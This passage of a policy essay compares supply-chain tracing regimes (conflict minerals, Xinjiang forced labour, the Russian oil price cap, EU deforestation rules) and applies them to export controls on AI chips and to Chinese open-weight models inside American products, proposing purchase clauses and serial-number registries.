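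Companies relied heavily on surveys of their suppliers. Of those that sent surveys, 42% reported that some suppliers hadn't replied, and 43% of all companies complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers. Some suppliers listed the sources for everything they made, including products the customer had never bought. Smelters often treated their sources as a trade secret.

GAO also found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, and linked the rule to a spread of violence around small gold mines. The SEC disputed some of GAO's findings and methods. Reducing violence is a demanding test for a reporting rule, and experts told GAO that the rule had encouraged companies to track their minerals. But a company can comply year after year by saying that it doesn't know. Companies still had to file by 1 June this year, with some relief from enforcement, according to Skadden's *Conflict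 Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026). A bill to repeal the requirements, the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 7085* (2026), cleared committee in March.

**A presumption of guilt** gives importers a much stronger reason to trace their goods. Since June 2022, the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act has presumed that forced labour went into any good made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region or by a company on a US government list. To import a good, a buyer must either rebut that presumption with "clear and convincing" evidence or show that the law doesn't apply because nothing in the good came from Xinjiang or a listed company.

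In the law's first two years, US customs examined more than 9,000 shipments worth over $3.4 billion. It released thousands of them, mostly after importers showed that the inputs came from elsewhere. Once their goods were held at the port, solar companies produced records tracing their panels back to the quartz, which shows that tracing through many stages is possible.

Importers complied with the law partly by changing suppliers. Researchers at Sheffield Hallam University found that some solar manufacturers had set up separate supply chains for the American market while still using material from Xinjiang in panels for other countries. The law therefore did more to keep Xinjiang material out of American imports than to reduce the overall trade in it. It also favoured large importers, which could cover the expense of the paperwork and delays.

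A **safe harbour** protects buyers or service providers who have made specified checks from penalties, even if the goods prove illicit. The G7 countries, the EU and Australia used one in December 2022, when they barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian crude oil sold for more than $60 a barrel. Insurers rarely see the sales contract, so they could rely on a customer's signed declaration that the price was within the cap. An insurer that collected the declaration in good faith faced no penalty, even if the declaration was false.

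By October 2023 Russia was selling nearly all its seaborne crude above the cap, according to the Kyiv School of Economics, and Western companies were still shipping or insuring a sizable share of it, so some of those declarations must have been false. Declarations could not have stopped the rest of the oil, which travelled on tankers that used no Western services. That December the governments began to require a new declaration for each voyage. They also began to require a breakdown of shipping costs on request, because traders could hide part of the oil's price in inflated freight charges.

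The safe harbour rewarded insurers for holding a document, whether or not it was true. The warranties on diamond invoices have the same flaw. A safe harbour would work better if it depended on a check that the seller can't fake.

**Duties on the first importer** spare later buyers from repeating the work. The EU deforestation law covers products such as coffee, cocoa, beef and wood. The original law required large companies at every stage to file or confirm due diligence statements. Under an amendment of December 2025, only the first company to place a product on the EU market files a full statement, with coordinates for the land where it was produced. The next company keeps the statement's reference number, and companies further down have even lighter duties.

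The amendment also postponed the start to 30 December 2026 for large and medium-sized companies, so there are no results yet. The EU's older timber law, which had applied since 2013, also put the main duty on first importers. In 2021 a European Commission review concluded that the older law had not met its aim of curbing illegal logging and the trade in illegal timber.

A duty on the first importer of chips would apply too early in the supply chain. The first company to import servers into Malaysia may have valid papers and then sell the servers to a smuggler a month later. The approach suits model weights better, because the company that first builds a product on somebody else's model knows which model it chose.

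### Judging the country

The philosopher Leif Wenar would judge the exporting country instead of tracing shipments. In *Blood Oil* (2016), he argues that a country's oil and minerals belong to its people, so a ruler whom the people can't hold to account has no right to sell them, and whoever buys from that ruler is receiving stolen goods. He wants importing countries to ban purchases of natural resources from any country whose people lack minimal political rights and civil liberties, as judged by published ratings such as those of Freedom House, an American research group.

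A buyer would then need to know only which country the oil came from. Wenar proposes tariffs on third countries' exports to discourage them from buying the oil and selling goods made with it. The tariff revenue would go into a trust for the people of the country that had lost the oil, who would receive it once they had a minimally accountable government.

This asks much less of buyers, but it treats honest and dishonest sellers in a country alike. Something similar has already happened without a law requiring it. In 2015 testimony cited by the House Financial Services Committee, a Rwandan minister told Congress that companies worried about the conflict-minerals rule were creating an "Africa-free" market instead of a conflict-free one. Wenar could reply that a ban with public criteria gives the country a way to regain its buyers, which it lacks when companies leave quietly.

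Wenar's method of rating countries might work for AI chips, although his moral argument does not apply, because a smuggled H100 isn't the stolen property of the Malaysian people. The United States could rate countries on whether they prosecute smugglers, share customs data and let inspectors in. An operator who is offered used servers would then ask which countries they had been in, which is easier to find out than the name of every owner. BIS's November rule already singles out Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, and public criteria would show their governments more clearly how to get off the list.

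A country rating can't establish that a particular server is legitimate, though. The best-documented schemes ran through countries with a lot of lawful trade, and some began in the United States.

### What a chip buyer has to know

US export rules excuse some ignorance but not all of it. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* (2025) explains that the rules define "knowledge" to include "an awareness of a high probability" of a violation. BIS can infer that awareness if someone consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning them.

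The definition matters to buyers because of General Prohibition 10. The rule applies to anyone who knows that a violation involving a controlled item has occurred or is about to occur. That person may not buy, sell, store, use, transport or service the item without permission. The operator with the forty servers could therefore break the law just by running them, even though it had no part in the smuggling.

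The rules set no percentage for a high probability. A 5% chance that used chips are illicit surely doesn't qualify, and the 19% chance for chips with a gap in their records probably doesn't either. But suppose the operator asks for the serial numbers, and 60% of smugglers refuse to give them compared with 5% of honest sellers. Among the 265 chips with gaps, sellers would then refuse for about 30 illicit chips and 11 lawful ones, so a chip whose seller refuses has about a 74% chance of being illicit. An operator who buys after a refusal will struggle to claim ignorance.

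BIS calls warning signs of this kind red flags, and it published a list for AI chips in May 2025. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes several cases that illustrate them:

- **ALX Solutions.** The founders of this California company allegedly set it up 20 days after the chips in question began to need licences. The payments came from companies that weren't receiving the goods.
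- **Janford Realtor.** Prosecutors say that smugglers ordered AI chips through this Florida company, which had no legitimate role in the chip industry.
- **Operation Gatekeeper.** Members of a smuggling network allegedly replaced the manufacturer's labels with those of an invented brand and described the chips as "adapters".

Most of these signs are easier for a seller or a bank to see than for a later buyer. The buyer can still notice altered labels, a new company with no trading history, a request to pay a third party, or servers that have been in crates for a year. It can also require a written promise of lawful origin, which is weak evidence but may help it recover its money.

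Morrison Foerster advises that no single measure is enough in every case and that omitting one doesn't necessarily make the rest inadequate. This is sensible legal advice, but it leaves small operators unsure when they have done enough. A published list of checks would help, with a safe harbour for buyers who complete them and find nothing wrong.

Buyers also need a safe way to report what they learn after the purchase. If an operator discovers in March that the servers it bought in January are illicit, General Prohibition 10 appears to bar it from using, selling or even keeping them. It can tell BIS and ask for permission to continue, but BIS may take time to answer or may refuse. That risk gives operators a strong reason not to check servers they have already bought. BIS could promise that anyone who made the listed checks before buying, and who reports a problem promptly, may keep running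 the servers where they are until BIS decides.

### The Ascend warning

In May 2025, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* warned that advanced AI chips designed by Chinese companies had probably involved a breach of US export rules, and that using them anywhere could bring fines or imprisonment. It named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D.

BIS reasoned that Chinese companies had probably designed these chips with American software or made them on equipment derived from American technology. Sending the designs to the factory would therefore have required a US licence, and sending the finished chips back would have required another. BIS told prospective buyers to confirm with their suppliers that both licences existed. It made an exception for people who obtain a chip only to test what it can do.

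Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* compares the guidance to a formal notice sent to the whole industry. After such a notice, a company can hardly claim to be unaware of the risk. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* notes that buyers can overcome the presumption in principle but will find it difficult in practice. Huawei has been under US export restrictions since 2019, so few suppliers could produce the licences, and the guidance works much more like a ban than a duty to trace.

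Buyers' inability to trace chips is a weak objection to the BIS guidance on Huawei Ascend chips, because buyers can recognize the brand and choose another. A stronger objection is that the United States is claiming authority over Chinese chips even when a Malaysian company uses them in Malaysia. China called the guidance "unilateral bullying", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Urges BIS to Rescind Guidance Outlining Restrictions on Huawei Ascend Chips* (2025). BIS can't inspect most of the places where people use Ascend chips, so the guidance depends largely on companies' fear of losing access to American technology. That fear may have had some effect in Malaysia, where a deputy minister announced a national AI project using Ascend chips the week after the guidance was issued, then withdrew the remarks a day later without explanation.

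A presumption like this would not work for used Nvidia chips, because a smuggled H100 looks the same as a lawful one. Presuming that every used H100 was illicit would close the lawful resale market too. BIS would need a way to identify individual chips, as it did with aircraft. Covington's *Unpacking the BIS Guidance on Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) traces the logic of the Ascend guidance to BIS's actions on planes bound for Russia and Belarus. In March 2022 BIS published a list of about 100 aircraft by tail number and warned that anyone who refuelled or repaired them risked breaking the law. A mechanic in Dubai could check a plane's tail number against the list without investigating its history.

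### Chinese models in American products

Buyers of AI models face a similar question about origin, though in most cases no law yet forbids the purchase. CDO Magazine reported that private American companies could still lawfully use Chinese models in July 2026. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) warned in a joint report that Chinese open-weight models were spreading through the American economy and that much of their use was hard to track. The committees' chairmen compare this to the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment, but consider models harder to trace. A company can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and pass it on inside other products without saying where it came from.

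Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises what the committees found at the three companies they examined. Airbnb ran customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handled about 80,000 interactions a day. The delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each. The first 20 or so pages of the committees' 50-page report contain no allegation that any of the companies broke the law.

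Both companies could evidently give the committees detailed answers about models they had chosen themselves. DoorDash had a spending threshold for deciding which ones to count. So it seems fair to require large companies to know which models they download and deploy.

This approach fails with the third company, Anysphere, which makes Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which the public learned only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* names that model as Kimi 2.5 and says Cursor drew criticism for using it. A bank whose programmers used Cursor could not have found this in its own records. It could have asked Anysphere, but only if it had thought to ask which model Composer 2 was built on as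 well as who made it. Foley & Lardner's *AI Bills of Materials (AI BOMs) and Model Provenance* (2026) warns that an ordinary questionnaire about a vendor's security may not reveal the open-source model inside its product.

The committees' main recommendations include a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). According to Bot Mutiny, the ban in federal work would have a narrow waiver process. In July, Senator Tom Cotton had called for a ban covering agencies and contractors, arguing that hidden back doors were possible and that auditing gave only "limited assurances" (letter quoted in Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*).

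The ingredients list is at an early stage. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published guidance this year on the minimum elements an AI ingredients list should include, such as models' origins and training datasets, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). The guidance is voluntary. No binding government-wide policy required US federal agencies to obtain such lists even for ordinary software, according to a 2025 US notice cited in TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements*. A paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, which CyberScoop reported on, supports AI ingredients lists but says they need more groundwork first.

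### Writing the purchase clause

A federal ban on Chinese AI models would need a contract clause, and the tested clause that bans Huawei equipment could serve as a template. It requires contractors to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they use the banned equipment. The regulation defines this as an inquiry designed to uncover information the company already has, and does not require an audit.

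A duty like this is easy to meet, but for AI models it would excuse too much. A contractor that had never asked its software suppliers about their models would have nothing in its files and could truthfully report that it had found nothing. The clause could instead require the contractor to put a few questions to each supplier whose product does a substantial part of the work:

- Which model does the product run on, and who made it?
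- Which earlier models' weights went into it?
- Will you tell us before you change either of these?

The supplier would answer in writing, be liable for false answers, and put the same questions to its own suppliers. The contractor would not be liable for a lie it had no reason to suspect, but it could not ignore a refusal to answer. The company that chose the base model would do the checking and later companies would pass on its answer, similar to the arrangement under the amended EU deforestation law.

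The clause would also have to define a Chinese model. A ban on models "developed by" Chinese companies might not cover Composer 2, which an American company developed from Chinese weights. A ban on any model derived from Chinese weights would cover it, but would also cover a small Qwen model that an American laboratory had fully retrained. The right definition depends on the risk the buyer is worried about. Chinese origin matters if the worry is a hidden behaviour that survives further training. If the worry is customers' data reaching Beijing, who runs the servers matters more. Airbnb, for example, runs its Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States.

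Contractors would need time to comply. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could move most other uses almost immediately. A clause that took effect immediately would encourage companies that might be out of compliance to put off checking. The committees' chairmen acknowledged in a letter, quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026), that companies have practical reasons for choosing Chinese models, including lower costs.

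### Would a serial-number lookup be enough?

For chips, a registry would spare buyers most of the tracing. An unreported sale would come to light at the next lookup, when the people involved are usually still reachable, and the problem would be one missing entry instead of five companies' old files. The operator with the forty servers would not have to reconstruct the chain at all. But a lookup answers only some of its questions:

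| Question | Would a lookup answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is the reseller the recorded holder? | Yes |
| Did each sale since the registry opened have any licence it needed? | Yes, if the registry checked at the time |
| Is the chip in the box the one on record? | No, someone has to check the chip |
| Were sales before the registry opened lawful? | No |
| Did earlier owners tell the truth about who would use the chip? | No |
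| Who will use the chip next? | No, the operator has to check its own customers |

For a chip that has been in the registry since it left the factory, a registry lookup and a signed reply from the chip would be a fair basis for a safe harbour. Both checks are inexpensive and hard for the seller to fake. The operator would still have to act on obvious warning signs, but it has no realistic way to discover that an owner three sales back lied on a form, so punishing it for that lie would do little good.

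The used H100s are harder to trace because their early sales predate any registry and Nvidia's software can't confirm their identity. The operator could fairly be asked for the serial numbers, the reseller's own purchase invoice, the customs papers for the last border crossing if there was one, and an explanation if the price was unusually low. It should not have to produce records from all five sellers. Even if every seller is honest and keeps proper records 95% of the time, nearly a quarter of such chains would be missing at least one record.

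BIS could help before any registry exists by publishing the serial numbers of chips it knows to be missing, as it did with aircraft. The list would be easy to check but incomplete. If investigators know about only a quarter of smuggled chips, as Epoch AI's middle estimate assumes, and have the serial numbers of all of those, a buyer using the list would reject about 12 of the 50 illicit chips in every 1,000. The illicit share would fall from 5% of all chips to 3.8% of those that passed. A match should stop a sale, but a buyer shouldn't qualify for a safe harbour just because it found no match.

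A fine-tuned model has no equivalent of a serial number, because further training changes its hash. A registry could give each published model a reference number and require anyone who releases a derived model to list its parents' numbers. That would help a buyer whose supplier is honest but disorganised. If the supplier leaves a parent out, as the hobbyist did with the legal-advice model, the lookup will return a valid entry with no sign of the omission.

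Ancestry tests can catch some of these omissions, but a typical buyer can't run the best ones. A company that uses Cursor over the internet never receives Composer 2's weights, so it can test only the replies, which give weaker evidence. A government laboratory or accredited auditor could more efficiently test widely used products once, with access to the weights, and publish the results. Buyers could then be required to ask the supplier for a written list of the model's parents, check the published results, and stop using the product within a fixed period if the supplier's answer proves false.
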